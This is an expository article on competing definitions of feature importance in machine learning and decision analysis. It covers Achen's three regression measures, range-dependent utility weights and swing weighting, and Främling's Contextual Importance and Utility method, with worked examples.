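# Global and Local Feature Importance in Machine Learning: Competing Definitions and When They Agree

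## What it means to score a feature, for a whole dataset and for one prediction

A feature importance score measures how much one input matters to a predictive model. A bank can use such scores to tell an applicant why its model turned down a loan, and a biologist can use them to decide which genes to study next. Many formulas produce these scores, and they often rank the same inputs differently. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviewed only the formulas for ordinary linear regression and concluded that none of them has a convincing theoretical basis yet. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, argued that the phrase "variable importance" has no meaning until the writer names a specific measure.

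### Models, features and loss

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. A lender's model might use the applicant's age, the amount requested and the number of open bank accounts. Statisticians call features "regressors" or "covariates", and decision theorists call them "attributes" or "criteria". We write x for one applicant's full list of values and x_j for the value of feature j. The output f(x) is the prediction, which could be a probability of default, a price or a score for ranking people.

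A loss function measures how far a prediction f(x) is from the true outcome y, for example by the squared error (y − f(x))². The model's error is its average loss over a dataset. Only some importance scores need y, because a prediction can be computed from the model and the inputs alone, while a loss also requires the outcome.

The simplest useful model is linear:

f(x) = w0 + Σ w_j x_j

The coefficient w_j of feature j is the amount the prediction changes when x_j increases by one unit and the other features stay the same. The intercept w0 is the prediction when every feature is zero.

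An additive model is slightly more general than a linear one. It replaces each term w_j x_j with a function of x_j alone, so the effect of age, for example, can rise until fifty and then fall. But the effect of age can't depend on income. That would be an interaction, a part of the output that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce. Neural networks and large tree models usually contain many interactions.

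Linear models are still the best place to compare definitions of importance, because most scores can be written as short formulas, which show where they differ. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that little research has worked out what methods for explaining predictions compute when the model is neither linear nor additive.

### One prediction or all of them, the model or the world

People may mean quite different things when they ask how important a feature is, and the score alone doesn't show which one was measured.

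Feature importance methods differ partly in scope. *VARSHAP* (2025) gives the usual definitions: a global method assigns each feature a single value for its average influence across the model's predictions, while a local method explains why the model made a particular prediction for one individual. A feature's global and local scores can differ without contradiction. For example, a feature that records a rare disease may decide a few predictions and have no effect on the rest.

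Still, global and local scores should be related. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, describe a loan model for which age is crucial globally but plays no part in the prediction for any single borrower, which would be baffling. It seems natural for the global score to summarize the local ones, and they propose that it equal the average of the local scores. But local scores can be positive or negative and may cancel in a plain average, so one has to choose how to summarize them.

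The other difference is whether the question concerns the model or the world that produced the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* If a dataset records people's height in both centimeters and inches, and a model uses only the centimeters, then changing the inches column can't change a prediction, so inches have no importance to that model. It is also correct to say that the two columns have the same importance as information about the people.

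The distinction also matters in practice, because learning what a model does with a feature generally requires running the model on inputs one chooses. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method for cases where that is impossible. It estimates scores from the data and a record of the model's predictions. Because the method has no access to the model, its scores can only be true to the data.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of question:

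- An engineer who wants to check that a model works as intended asks which features drive its predictions across all cases (global, about the model).
- An applicant asks which entries on the form led the bank's model to refuse the loan, and what to change (local, about the model).
- A cancer biologist asks which genes affect how leukemia patients respond to a drug, and doesn't much care which model helps find them (global, about the world).
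- A doctor asks which of John Doe's characteristics was responsible for his stroke (local, about the world).

Harel and colleagues sorted published methods into these four cells and found none that belonged in the last. They suspect that cell is empty because it requires estimating an individual causal effect, which is notoriously hard, since no one can observe the same John Doe with lower blood pressure. They also prove that some plausible requirements for consistency between the cells conflict with the properties that define well-known scores.

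*Rule of Thumb* (2026) classifies methods by whether they are global or local, and by whether they score a feature on sensitivity (the output changes when the feature does) or predictiveness (the feature improves the predictions). According to the paper, every earlier local method relied on sensitivity. This distinction differs from the one between model and world, as permutation importance shows. Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across the dataset. It describes one particular fitted model, since a different model might not use the feature, but it also describes the world, because the error depends on the true outcomes.

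### Achen's three meanings

Statisticians faced these questions long before machine learning. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, traces the first measure of variable importance to Sewall Wright's 1921 work on causal paths. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, notes that the psychologist Richard Darlington had reviewed several competing measures by 1968. She adds that researchers in different fields have kept reinventing the same measures because there is no accepted method.

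The political scientist Christopher Achen made the clearest early attempt to distinguish the meanings of importance. In a chapter of a 1982 book on regression, he separated theoretical importance, level importance and dispersion importance.

Theoretical importance is the coefficient w_j, the effect of one more unit of the feature with the others held fixed. Achen considered it the right measure when the feature has a natural scale. Otherwise, the coefficient depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. As Grömping points out, switching height from centimeters to meters multiplies its coefficient by one hundred.

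Even sensible units may not settle which feature matters more. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each apple eaten per week goes with 1.5 fewer visits to the doctor per year, and each orange with 0.25 fewer. Apples rank higher per piece of fruit. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, oranges rank higher per dollar, because a dollar buys two apples, which go with three fewer visits, or twenty oranges, which go with five fewer. King then adds a third feature, the person's opinion of doctors on a ten-point scale, with a coefficient of 2. Opinions and apples have no common unit, so it makes no sense to rank opinion higher because 2 is larger than 1.5.

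Level importance is the coefficient times the feature's mean, w_j · mean(x_j), which is the feature's contribution to the average outcome. It doesn't depend on the feature's units, because a change of units that multiplies the coefficient by a hundred also divides the mean by a hundred.

Dispersion importance is how much of the spread in outcomes comes from the feature. Many writers measure it as a share of the outcome's variance, and Coleman follows that tradition. But according to Grömping, Achen's own measure was the standardized coefficient, w_j · s_j / s_y, where s_j and s_y are the standard deviations of the feature and the outcome. This is how many of the outcome's standard deviations the prediction moves when the feature moves by one of its own. Achen also thought that people reported it far too often, to answer a question that is not usually of interest. If the features are uncorrelated,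 squaring the standardized coefficients gives the variance shares, so the two measures rank features identically, but the rankings can differ when features are correlated.

King objects to standardized coefficients mainly because they mix a feature's effect with how much the feature varies in the sample. In his example, three data points give a slope of 0.25 and a standardized coefficient of 0.50. Adding a fourth point far out on the fitted line leaves the slope at 0.25 but raises the standardized coefficient to about 0.98, because the feature's standard deviation increases from 1.16 to 8.39. This is a good reason not to read a standardized coefficient as theoretical importance. It is a weaker objection if the question is why outcomes differ across a population, since a feature that barely varies can't account for much of the difference.

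A regression by Holgersson, Norman and Tavassoli (2013), in *In the quest for economic significance*, shows how far apart the three meanings can be. They modeled the logarithm of income for 3,037 working children from poor urban families in Mexico. Two of their six features, the child's sex and the number of small children in the family, had almost no effect on any measure. These are the other four:

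| Feature | Coefficient | Share of mean log income | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| In school (yes = 1) | −0.393 | −2.2% | −0.162 |
| Age in years | 0.154 | 45.9% | 0.299 |
| Working hours per week | 0.0103 | 8.3% | 0.204 |
| Family income | 0.000342 | 8.1% | 0.365 |

Being in school has the largest coefficient, age contributes most to the average, and family income has the largest standardized coefficient. Family income also has the smallest raw coefficient of the six features, because it is measured in single units of currency and its mean is above 1,200. Working hours and family income are nearly tied on level importance, though their coefficients differ by a factor of about thirty. All three measures come from the same fitted model, so differences in sampling or fitting can't explain why they disagree.

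Holgersson and colleagues observe that their measure doesn't change when a feature is converted from euros to dollars. It does change when the feature's zero point moves. If they had counted age from six, the youngest age in the sample, instead of from birth, every prediction would be the same, but the share for age would drop from 45.9% to about 28%, and the intercept would absorb the difference. A claim about how much a feature contributes to a level therefore always needs a reference point.

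Economists seem to mean this kind of comparison by "economic importance." In *Beyond the Stars*, Sterck (2016) surveyed them on the term, and a large majority took it to mean a variable's contribution to deviations in the level of the outcome, which is not a share of the mean or the variance.

### A small example

The Mexican data have mismatched units and correlated features, which makes it tempting to blame the disagreement on those. It helps to have a case with neither. Consider a score

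f = A + B

in which A and B are independent and both count points on the same scale. A is 0 for 99% of people and 10 for the remaining 1%. B is spread evenly between 0 and 6. In the notation above, w0 is 0 and both coefficients are 1. One could picture a triage score, where B is the general severity of a patient's condition and A adds ten points for a rare emergency.

Which feature matters more depends on what the score is used for. The coefficients are equal, so an extra point of A raises the score as much as an extra point of B. For 99 people in 100, A adds nothing, so their scores lie between 0 and 6 and differ only because of B. The hundredth person gets 10 points from A and scores between 10 and 16, so A alone determines who goes to the front of the queue. A is therefore more useful to a nurse who wants to spot the most urgent patients, while B is much more useful for guessing a typical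 patient's score.

Grömping writes that the question of relative importance has a simple and unique answer when regressors are uncorrelated. This is true for the measures she studies, which divide up the variance, but the nurse still has to decide whether variance is the right thing to divide.

### Three definitions

Three definitions of importance compete to answer the question about A and B, and each comes from a different line of work.

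In decision analysis, which studies choices among options with several features, a feature's importance is its weight in a utility model. The model computes an option's value by multiplying each feature's utility by its weight and adding the results. Utility measures how desirable the feature's level is, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best.

In statistics and much of machine learning, a feature's importance is how much the prediction error grows without the information in that feature.

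In research on explaining individual predictions, a feature's importance is the part of the difference between one prediction and a baseline that the explanation method attributes to that feature. The baseline is a reference value, such as the average prediction.

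## Importance as a weight in a utility model

Decision analysts call their model of what a person wants a multi-attribute utility function. The most common version is additive, so the utility of an apartment, for example, is a weighted sum of the utilities of its rent, its commute and its other features:

u(x) = Σ k_j u_j(x_j)

Here u_j(x_j) is the utility of feature j, between 0 and 1, and k_j is its utility weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the overall utility also runs from 0 to 1.

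*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) illustrates the model with a student's average grade. Each course is a feature. Its utility is the student's grade in it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its weight is its share of the total credits. Suppose a student takes courses worth 5, 10 and 15 credits and earns 90%, 60% and 80% in them. The weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.75. On a grading scale from 4 to 10, this is 8.5.

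The 15-credit course has a weight of 1/2 for every student on the program, whatever their grade. The weight is how much the course can change the average. To tell whether the course pulled this student's average up or down, we need a baseline grade to compare with, such as the class average, and the weighted sum doesn't include one. Främling calls the comparison with a baseline "influence" and uses "importance" only for the weight.

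### When a weighted sum is legitimate

Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum. A garage may be worth a lot to someone who owns a car and nothing to someone who doesn't, so a person choosing a car and a garage together can't put a single value on the garage. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives two conditions that rule out most such cases.

Two features are preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, if rent and commute time are preferentially independent of the number of bedrooms, the extra rent someone would pay for a shorter commute doesn't depend on how many bedrooms the home has.

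A feature is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences among gambles on it stay the same whatever the fixed values of the other features. Keeney checked this with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital. The two features were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have and the percentage that expired unused. If shortage is utility independent of expiry, her choice between a certain 5% shortage and a 50-50 gamble between no shortage and a 10% shortage doesn't depend on how much blood expires.

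Keeney's theorem covers three or more features. Suppose one feature is utility independent of all the others, and each pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest. Then the utility function is either the weighted sum above or a multiplicative form,

1 + k u(x) = Π (1 + k k_j u_j(x_j))

where k is a nonzero constant. With two features, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other.

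To see which form applies, imagine an option with feature j at its best level and everything else at its worst. In both forms its utility is exactly k_j. If these utilities sum to 1, the function is additive. If they don't, it is multiplicative. Suppose there are two features and each has k_j = 0.4. An option that is best on both must have a utility of 1, but the two weights supply only 0.8. Solving for k gives

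u = 0.4 u_1 + 0.4 u_2 + 0.2 u_1 u_2

The last term is an interaction that belongs to neither feature alone, so the weights account for all of the utility only when the model is additive.

If the outcomes are certain, the person doesn't need to consider gambles. In a dialogue in Dyer and Smith (2022), *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith asks whether preferential independence among all the features is then enough for an additive function. Dyer says it is, but has a reservation about analysts who define each feature's value function separately.

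### Why a weight needs a range

Fixing an attribute's worst level at 0 and its best at 1 ties its weight to the range between those levels. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, show this with a renter who values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If, on scales from 0 to 100, the $20 equals 10 points and the ten miles equal 50, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two gains to count equally.

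Now suppose every available apartment is between 5 and 15 miles from work. The same ten miles cover the whole distance scale, or 100 points, so rent must have ten times as much weight as distance. The renter's preferences have not changed. Distance lost half its weight relative to rent only because the farthest and closest apartments are no longer available.

The general rule takes a few lines. Let utility be linear in feature j over a range of width R. A change of size d in the feature then adds k_j · d/R to the total. If the range shrinks to r and the analyst stretches the utility scale to run from 0 to 1 again, the same change adds k′_j · d/r. It should be worth as much to the person as before, so

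k′_j = k_j · r/R

The analyst then divides all the weights by their new sum. If utility isn't linear, the analyst replaces the factor r/R with the share of the old utility scale that the new range covers.

This also shows how to turn the coefficients of a linear model into utility weights, if one treats the model's output as the utility. When feature j has range R_j,

k_j = |w_j| R_j / Σ_i |w_i| R_i

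Främling defines a feature's importance in a linear model as the coefficient w_j itself. This ranks features the same way as the formula when all features have the same range, as course grades do, but not in general. Främling's measure for trained models, Contextual Importance, uses ranges of the output instead.

In the triage score f = A + B, A can vary by 10 points and B by 6. Their utility weights are therefore 10/16 = 0.625 and 6/16 = 0.375, which makes A the more important feature even though it is 0 for 99 people in 100. A feature's weight depends on the range chosen for it, not on how often it takes each value. If nobody in the waiting room has the rare emergency, A has a range of zero among the patients present, and an analyst who used that range would give it a weight of zero. King's complaint that standardized coefficients mix a feature's effect with how much it happens to vary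 also applies here, with the range in place of the standard deviation.

### How analysts obtain the weights

The easiest way to get weights is to ask people how important each feature is, say on a scale from 0 to 100. The trouble is that nobody has specified a range, so it is unclear what the answers refer to. Swing weighting is a way to make the range explicit. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, used it with 42 students and staff at an American university, who had to choose among three cars. The steps were:

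1. The analyst describes an imaginary car with the worst level of each feature among the three. It cost $23,100, got 22 miles per gallon, and scored 5 out of 10 for performance and 4 out of 10 for style.
2. The person picks the one feature they would most like to raise to its best level among the three cars, then the next, until they have ranked all four improvements, or "swings".
3. The top-ranked swing gets 100 points.
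4. The person rates each of the other swings against it. If performance came first, they might have to say how much a rise in style from 4 to 7 matters compared with a rise in performance from 5 to 8.
5. The analyst divides each number of points by the total.

Someone who gave 100 points to performance, 80 to style, 50 to mileage and 20 to price would have swing weights of 0.40, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. Price gets a low weight because the cheapest car costs only $200 less than the most expensive. The method works because the imaginary car has a utility of 0 and raising feature j alone to its best level gives a utility of k_j, so comparing two swings is the same as comparing their weights.

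Trade-off methods are more demanding. *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* (Shanteau, 1980) describes a version in which the analyst offers a person two complete options, such as a 1976 car for $3,000 that gets 20 miles per gallon and a 1978 car for $5,000 that gets 30. The analyst then adjusts the numbers until the person has no preference between them. The two options must then have equal utility, which gives an equation the weights must satisfy.

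### Whether weights measure importance

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out this kind of model in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. They call the weights scaling constants and warn, as quoted by Shanteau, that "*scaling constants do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes*".

Many researchers who study judgment interpret a feature's weight as its importance. Shanteau thinks almost every school in the field would accept a dictionary definition of weight as relative importance. In psychologist Ward Edwards's approach, people rate the importance of each feature directly, and the analyst uses the ratings as weights. In social judgment theory, another school, researchers have a person judge a series of cases, fit a regression to the judgments, and interpret the regression weights as the importance the person gives to each feature.

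An example that Monat takes from Schoner, Wedley and Choo shows why Keeney and Raiffa objected. If every proposed design for a bridge far exceeds the safety standard, the remaining differences in safety hardly matter, so safety gets a weight near zero. That weight is right for choosing among those designs, but an engineer would be seriously mistaken to conclude from it that safety is unimportant in a bridge.

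The opposite mistake is to give safety a large weight out of a general belief that it is important. A trivial difference in safety might then decide the choice. To prevent this, *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) requires weights to be proportional to the value of a unit change on each feature's utility scale. Slides from INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, describe swing weights as covering both importance and the effect of the range. A utility weight therefore measures the importance of a particular swing, which the word "safety" alone doesn't identify.

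In practice, people do seem to rely on general convictions. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987), subjects traded off the cost of pollution control against the level of emissions, which mattered only as an indirect sign of illness. Nearly all of them gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory allows. The best-fitting explanation was that they set the weights from their general attitudes about which objectives matter more.

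Goldstein (1990), in *Judgments of relative importance in decision making*, distinguished a global and a local interpretation of importance. Under the global interpretation, importance is an attitude that stays stable across a person's decisions. Under the local one, it depends on the available options, so rent becomes less important to someone choosing between apartments that cost about the same.

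"Global" and "local" have different meanings in machine learning, where a local score belongs to a single prediction. Both of Goldstein's interpretations would count as global in machine learning, because in each one a single weight applies to every apartment on the list. Moving from his global to his local interpretation is like computing a global score on a smaller and more uniform dataset, rather than explaining why the model gave one apartment a high score.

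### Do people adjust their weights?

If people understood weights as the additive model requires, they would change them whenever a feature's range changed. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with a simple problem about cars that had two features, gas mileage and car weight in pounds. The experimenters supplied the utilities. Mileage ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon and had twice the importance weight of the other feature. An invention then doubles every car's mileage, so the range becomes 20 to 60, and the task is to decide what the importance weights should be now.

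The range is twice as wide, so the ratio should go from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 answered that the weights shouldn't change, and five gave exactly the right answer. Another 35 students were told that a change was needed and asked for its direction, and only seven got it right. The experimenters suspect that the wording confused this group.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how far people fall short of the weight adjustment the theory requires. Their range sensitivity index is the change a person makes divided by the change the theory requires, with each weight expressed as odds, k_j/(1 − k_j). An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In the mileage problem, a student who answered 3:1 would score (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. Von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and obtained weights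 both by asking for ratios directly and by a regression procedure. According to Monat's review, the index ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. Weights from the regression procedure were closer to the theory than those from direct ratios.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives these values of the index:

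| Method | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account to the extent that the task requires them to compare gains on one feature with gains on another, which a direct rating doesn't. But trade-offs have their own bias, since they gave more weight to the most important feature than the other two methods did.

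Perhaps people ignore the experimenter's range because they already have one in mind. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron ran six experiments, published in 1991, in which they varied what people knew about the ranges. Monat reports that the range had no effect on the weights in five of them and a substantial effect in the sixth. The features in the sixth were leadership and interpersonal skills, measured on arbitrary scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so they had only the experimenters' range to judge by. Beattie and Baron concluded that people have "true" weights that don't depend on context.

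Goldstein, however, had graduate students judge apartments whose rents covered either a wide or a narrow range, and found that their weights did shift. He concluded that people don't hold on to a global interpretation. But he didn't calculate whether the weights shifted as much as they should have, so his result is compatible with the partial adjustment that Fischer found.

Ranges affect what people choose as well as how they talk about weights. In *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* (1996), subjects evaluated apartments by rent and distance to campus. Some saw a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, and others saw the reverse. The preference between the same two apartments could reverse from one setting to the other. An additive utility function can't produce this reversal if its weights are properly adjusted for the range, because the adjustment keeps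 every trade-off the same.

*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices on offer led to more purchases. Adding a seemingly irrelevant option to the choice set raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17%. These results would be expected if people judge a price difference relative to the range of prices on offer and don't increase the weight of price enough to compensate. A $10 difference would then feel smaller when prices vary by $100 than when they vary by $20.

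### Adjust the weights or fix the scales

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt also had 20 students reassess their weights in two larger problems, one about apartments and one about sites for gas plants. Only 19 of the 40 new weights moved in the right direction and only one was correct, though the required changes were small. But the best option under the student's weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only three cases.

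Monat constructed an example in which the error does matter. A buyer says price has a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style have 0.1 each. The three cars on the shortlist cost almost the same. The table gives their scores on a local scale, where the worst of the three on each attribute gets 0 and the best gets 10.

| Feature | Stated weight | Corrected weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
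|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | 0.179 | $16,100 → 0 | $16,000 → 5 | $15,900 → 10 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 0.205 | 26 → 10 | 23 → 2.5 | 22 → 0 |
| Performance | 0.1 | 0.308 | 8 → 10 | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Style | 0.1 | 0.308 | 7 → 10 | 5 → 3.3 | 4 → 0 |
| Total, stated weights | | | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total, corrected weights | | | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With the stated weights, the Cavalier wins easily because price has the most weight and a $200 saving earns the full ten points. The correction multiplies each weight by r/R. Monat assumes that the buyer had a price range of $8,000 in mind, so the weight of price falls to 0.7 × 200/8,000 = 0.0175. The other corrected weights, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, correspond to full ranges of 20 miles per gallon for fuel economy and 10 points each for performance and style. Dividing each corrected weight by their sum, 0.0975, gives the corrected column,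 and the Accord wins by a wide margin.

Monat then tries a partial correction, with an index of 0.62 for price, about what Fischer found for swing weights. The Cavalier still wins, but only by 5.07 to 4.94. The Accord is worst on price and best on everything else, and the Cavalier is the reverse, so the Accord wins whenever price has less than half the total weight. An index of about 0.63 would produce a tie. The example shows that swing weights can fail, but Monat chose the numbers to make failure likely.

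Monat proposes keeping the weights and changing the scales. The buyer names a price that would score 10, say $12,000, and one that would score 0, say $20,000. On this global scale, the three cars score 4.875, 5 and 5.125 for price. Even with a weight of 0.7 on price, these differences are too small to outweigh the Accord's other advantages.

This is mathematically the same correction. On the fixed scale, a price difference of d contributes k_j · d/R. A properly adjusted weight on the local scale gives the same contribution, apart from a common factor that can't affect the ranking. The dispute is therefore about whether people can judge swings better than they can name endpoints and state weights that go with them, which is a question of psychology.

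Monat argues that fixed scales match how people think. When 42 people rated two restaurants from 0 to 10 without further guidance, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. In the experiment with the three cars, combining importance ratings with global scales ranked the Accord first and the Saturn second for all 42 participants. With swing weights, the Accord came first for 41 participants, but the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn for six. A similar experiment with televisions also favored global scales, and one with electric guitars found little difference. When the two methods disagreed, people had given price a swing weight of about a third, although the prices differed by less than 1%, compared with about a tenth when the methods agreed.

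These results depend on Monat's view of the right answer. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier and offered one more mile per gallon and one more point for style. A buyer who would rather keep the $100 isn't making a mistake, so the six people may have had different preferences.

The weights are a bigger problem. Monat told participants to disregard the three cars when they rated the importance of each feature, but did not tie those ratings to the endpoints they had named. Across participants, the price that deserved a 0 ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the price that deserved a 10 from $10,000 to $22,000. If someone had a different range in mind when rating the importance of price, their weight doesn't match their scale. Monat speculates that people unconsciously use their own global ranges when they talk about importance, but says this still needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber's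 results give some reason for doubt, since weights based on an "intuitive" range did no better than weights for the ranges they had specified. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the extremes of a global scale.

Swing weights make both ends of every comparison explicit, so the person and the analyst know what the number means. They also did better than direct ratings by a factor of five in Fischer's figures. However, adding a cheaper car to the list can change the price range and require new weights.

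Analysts can avoid this by asking for swing weights over a wide, fixed range, such as how much a drop in price from $20,000 to $12,000 matters compared with a rise in mileage from 15 to 35. Some already combine global scales with swing weights. The additive model requires only that each weight match its scale, which it does when the swings and the scores cover the same range. Monat questions the practice because it seems to correct for the range twice, but it would do so only if the swings covered the narrow range of the shortlist while the scores used the wide one.

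## Measuring a utility weight in a trained model: Contextual Importance

In an additive utility model, the weight k_j is the share of the whole utility scale that an option gains when feature j goes from its worst level to its best. A neural network has no multiplier that belongs to a single feature, so utility weights can't be read off it directly. But anyone who can run the network can measure a similar share by changing one input and recording how far the output moves.

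Kary Främling turned this idea into a method called Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU). In *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, Främling (2024) dates the method to a 1992 thesis. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* that no paper on CIU appeared between 1996 and 2019. Främling's 2023 paper comparing importance with influence restates the method for current machine learning models.

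### Importance, utility and influence

Take one input x, such as a loan applicant, and let feature j run through all the values in its range while the other features stay as they are. Call the lowest and highest outputs min_j and max_j. Let MIN and MAX be the ends of the model's whole output range, and suppose that higher outputs are better. Then

CI_j = (max_j − min_j) / (MAX − MIN)

CU_j = (f(x) − min_j) / (max_j − min_j)

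φ_j = CI_j × (CU_j − b)

Contextual Importance (CI) is the share of the output range that the feature can cover for this applicant. Contextual Utility (CU) is where the applicant's current value falls between the worst possible value (0) and the best (1). Contextual influence, φ, compares that position with a baseline b, usually 0.5.

Utility depends on a person's preferences. If a model predicts house prices, a seller prefers a high output and a buyer a low one. A feature with a CU of 0.8 for the seller has a CU of 0.2 for the buyer, but its CI is the same for both.

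In a linear model, CI equals the utility weight from the previous section, k_j = |w_j| R_j / Σ_i |w_i| R_i, and CU equals the utility u_j(x_j). *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) presents CI and CU as estimates of these two terms for any model. For the student with three courses, the 15-credit course has a CI of 1/2 and a CU of 0.8.

CI therefore depends on a feature's range as well as its coefficient. In f = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2, with both features between 0 and 1, the CI scores are 0.3 and 0.7. If x_1 runs from 0 to 5 instead, it can change the output by 1.5, out of a total output range of 2.2. Its CI rises to 0.68 and it becomes the more important feature, though neither coefficient has changed.

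### The scores at one input

A function from Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, shows the calculation for a curved model:

f = (√x_1 + x_2²) / 2

Both features and the output range from 0 to 1. At x_1 = 0.1 and x_2 = 0.2, the output is (0.316 + 0.04)/2 = 0.178.

| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output as the feature varies | 0.020 | 0.158 |
| Highest output as the feature varies | 0.520 | 0.658 |
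| CI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CU | 0.316 | 0.04 |
| φ, with b = 0.5 | −0.092 | −0.230 |

The features are equally important, but x_2 has the lower utility even though its value is twice as large, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. Multiplying each CI by its CU and adding the results gives 0.158 + 0.020 = 0.178, which equals the model's output. The sum always equals the output for an additive model when MIN and MAX are the true ends of its range and the output scale runs from 0 to 1.

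A feature of an additive model has the same CI at every input. In other models, a feature's importance depends on the rest of the input, which is why the measure is called "contextual". Främling gives the example of outdoor temperature, which matters a great deal to someone's comfort only while they are outdoors.

Främling and colleagues illustrate this with a sombrero-shaped function, f = sin(r)/r, where r is the distance of the point (x_1, x_2) from the origin. Both features run from −10 to 10 and the output from −0.217 to 1. At (−7.5, −1.5), varying x_1 moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664, which gives a CI of 0.724. Varying x_2 moves it only between −0.091 and 0.128, for a CI of 0.18. The function is symmetric in the two features, so neither is more important overall. But x_2 is already near zero here, so changing x_1 can bring the point close to the origin, where the function peaks,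 while changing x_2 leaves it at least 7.5 away.

The definition also covers groups of features, which Främling calls intermediate concepts. For an iris that a neural network classified as the species Virginica, petal length had a CI of 0.638, petal width 0.448, and the two together 0.903. Groups are useful when features overlap and no single one can change the output much, as when a model predicts a house's price from 80 features.

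Influence is the least settled of the three quantities because it needs a baseline, b. The usual value of 0.5 is the midpoint between the worst and best utility, which may be far from the average, although Främling reads it as "averagely good". In the triage score f = A + B, consider a patient with A = 0 and B = 3. Feature A has a CI of 0.625 and a CU of 0, so its influence is −0.31. That looks like a strong reason for a low score, even though 99 patients in 100 have the same value of A. If b were the average utility of A, 0.01, the influence would be only −0.006.

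Published values of φ can also be twice what the printed formula gives. Främling and colleagues multiply the formula by two so that influence runs from −1 to 1. The formula printed in the 2023 paper omits this factor, but the paper's figures for two real datasets include it.

### Estimating the highest and lowest outputs

Finding min_j and max_j is the only hard part of the computation. For one numerical feature, Främling's software does it by sampling:

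1. It starts with the instance itself, for example the loan applicant's actual data.
2. It makes a copy in which feature j has its minimum value.
3. It makes another copy in which feature j has its maximum value.
4. It makes further copies with random values in between, until it has the number of samples the user wants.
5. It runs the model on every copy and takes the lowest and highest outputs.

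For a categorical feature, the method tries every category. The range of each numerical feature comes from the user or the training data. MIN and MAX are 0 and 1 if the model predicts a probability, and otherwise usually the lowest and highest outputs in the training data. A global score is the average CI over many instances. In the 2023 experiments, Främling averaged over 500 or 1,000 randomly chosen instances.

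The estimate is exact if the output only rises or only falls across the feature's range, because the extremes are then at the ends. Otherwise, sampling can underestimate the difference between min_j and max_j but never overestimate it. The Python package uses 100 samples by default. If the output has a narrow peak that covers 1% of the feature's range, 98 random values will all miss it about 37% of the time. With a thousand samples, at least one would almost certainly land on the peak.

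The procedure requires access to the model but not to the true outcomes, and it doesn't need a dataset if the user supplies the ranges. Främling rewrote the Python package at the end of 2023 and released version 0.8 of the R package in June 2025 (Främling, 2025, *Package {ciu}*).

### What CI offers that influence does not

If an applicant is average in every respect and the bank's model is linear, the prediction is also average. A method that divides the difference between the prediction and the average among the features then gives every feature a score of zero. Främling calls this a null explanation, and it could mislead the applicant into thinking that nothing on the form matters. The CI scores are the same for this applicant as for any other, and they show which features could change the outcome.

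CI and CU together also show in which direction there is room to move. It follows from the definitions that

CI_j × (1 − CU_j) = (max_j − f(x)) / (MAX − MIN)

If the output is a probability of approval, this is the most the applicant could gain by changing feature j alone. In the square-root example, changing x_2 could raise the output by 0.48 and changing x_1 could raise it by 0.34, so x_2 is the better feature to change. Främling draws each feature as a pale bar of length CI, with a solid bar covering the fraction CU. The remaining pale part is the possible gain.

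A refused applicant could use such a chart to decide which feature to try changing first. The chart doesn't show what value to aim for or what it would take to reach it, and it can show a large possible gain from a feature the applicant can't change, such as age. Främling acknowledges these limits and adds that changing one feature may alter the scores of the others.

Defenders of influence can reply that zero is the right answer, because influence explains why a prediction differs from the average. When the prediction equals the average, there is no difference to explain. The null explanation fails only if the applicant wanted to know what could change.

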